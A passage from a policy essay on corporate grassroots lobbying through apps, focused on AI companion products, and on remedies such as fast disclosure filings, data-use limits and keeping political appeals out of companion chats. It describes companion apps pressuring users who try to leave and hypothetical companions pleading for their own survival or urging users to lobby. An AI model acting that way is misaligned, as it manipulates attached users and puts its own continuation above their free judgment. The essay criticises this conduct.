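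Whether a company's campaign crowds out other people depends on the setting. If a hearing lasts three hours, every speaker a company brings in by bus takes time from someone else. An email inbox has no time limit, but staff have limited attention, and receiving many form letters may make them less willing to read the rest. Yates presents crowding out as a risk but does not measure it. A company's campaign doesn't always silence the other side. In New York, tenants and hotel workers defeated Airbnb despite years of organizing by its hosts.

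Defenders also point out that users have real interests, such as a rider who needs a car or a host who needs the income, and that companies make it easier for them to take part. But companies do this only for people who agree with them, and only when the companies need help. Yates considered whether corporate money might draw more people into politics permanently, and found no evidence so far that it does.

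The last defense is that officials can discount form letters, and many do. This protects officials from being misled by the number of messages, but it is hard on sincere users, whose messages count for less because a company made them easy to write.

### When the company helped create the attachment

A person who would grieve for an AI companion has as real an interest as a host who would lose income, even if the company helped create that interest. Uber encouraged people to buy cars and drive for it, and those drivers still had a real interest in being able to make their car payments.

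Users' attachment changes what a company is entitled to ask for. If users' distress at losing a product can block a rule, the company has a reason to make the product more distressing to lose. This resembles growing "too big to ban," except that the company could do it by deepening attachment as well as by adding users. Some companion apps already pressure people who try to say goodbye. A company that profits from such features should not also be able to cite the resulting distress as a reason to keep them.

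Officials can take the loss seriously without accepting the company's conclusion. A grieving user's letter is good evidence of how an abrupt shutdown would hurt that person, but it is weaker evidence on whether a company should be free to build the same attachment in new users. A legislature could give existing users notice, a copy of their conversations, and the right to keep their companions, while applying the new rule to everyone who joins later. Luka similarly restored Replika's earlier version only for people who had joined before a certain date.

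The way a company asks also matters more when users are attached. An Uber rider could ignore a pop-up without feeling guilty, but a user whose AI companion says a bill will end their relationship may feel that refusing to write to lawmakers means abandoning someone. The user's interest in the bill is still real, but they are less free to decide whether to act on it.

### Disclosure, data limits and separation

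Disclosure has the clearest legal support of the remedies. Yates recommends public registers that list spending on grassroots lobbying above a threshold, along with records of meetings between officials and the people a company has organized. He argues that Washington State shows such a register can work.

But registers are often too slow. Gross notes that federal reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. Even if they covered user campaigns, a campaign that began on the first day of a quarter could go unreported for more than three months. Canada gives a company two months to register after it crosses the threshold. Uber won its 2015 fight in New York within weeks. A legislature would do better to require a company that campaigns inside its app to file the text of its message and the number of recipients within a day or two. Officials would then know the source of a surge of emails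 in time to use the information, and the company would not have to name any users.

In Pennsylvania, a publication that urges the public to act must name whoever paid for it. This label informs people who read the appeal, but not the legislators who receive the resulting emails. A prompt filing would tell legislators who paid for the campaign.

Limits on data use would make it harder for a company to find the users who are most afraid of losing a companion, which disclosure can't do. A sensible limit would let the company show the same notice to every adult user in a state but bar it from using private conversations to choose recipients or tailor the appeal. The company could still ask for a zip code to find each user's representative, as TikTok did.

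An American law of this kind would need careful drafting, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing, partly because it singled out particular speakers and messages. A ban on using intimate conversations for anything except providing the service would probably stand up better in court than a ban on political uses alone.

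The best remedy for AI companions is to keep political messages separate from personal conversation. The company could still make its case in a labeled notice outside the chat, and a companion could answer if a user asked about the bill. But the companion would not raise the subject, plead for its own survival or ask the user to write to anyone. Users would still have access to the same information, and the company would give up only the advantage of having a trusted companion deliver its message.

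This is also the remedy most open to a First Amendment challenge if a government imposed it, because the rule would apply specifically to speech about politics. A company could adopt it voluntarily. If the company published that promise and then broke it, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat that as deception.
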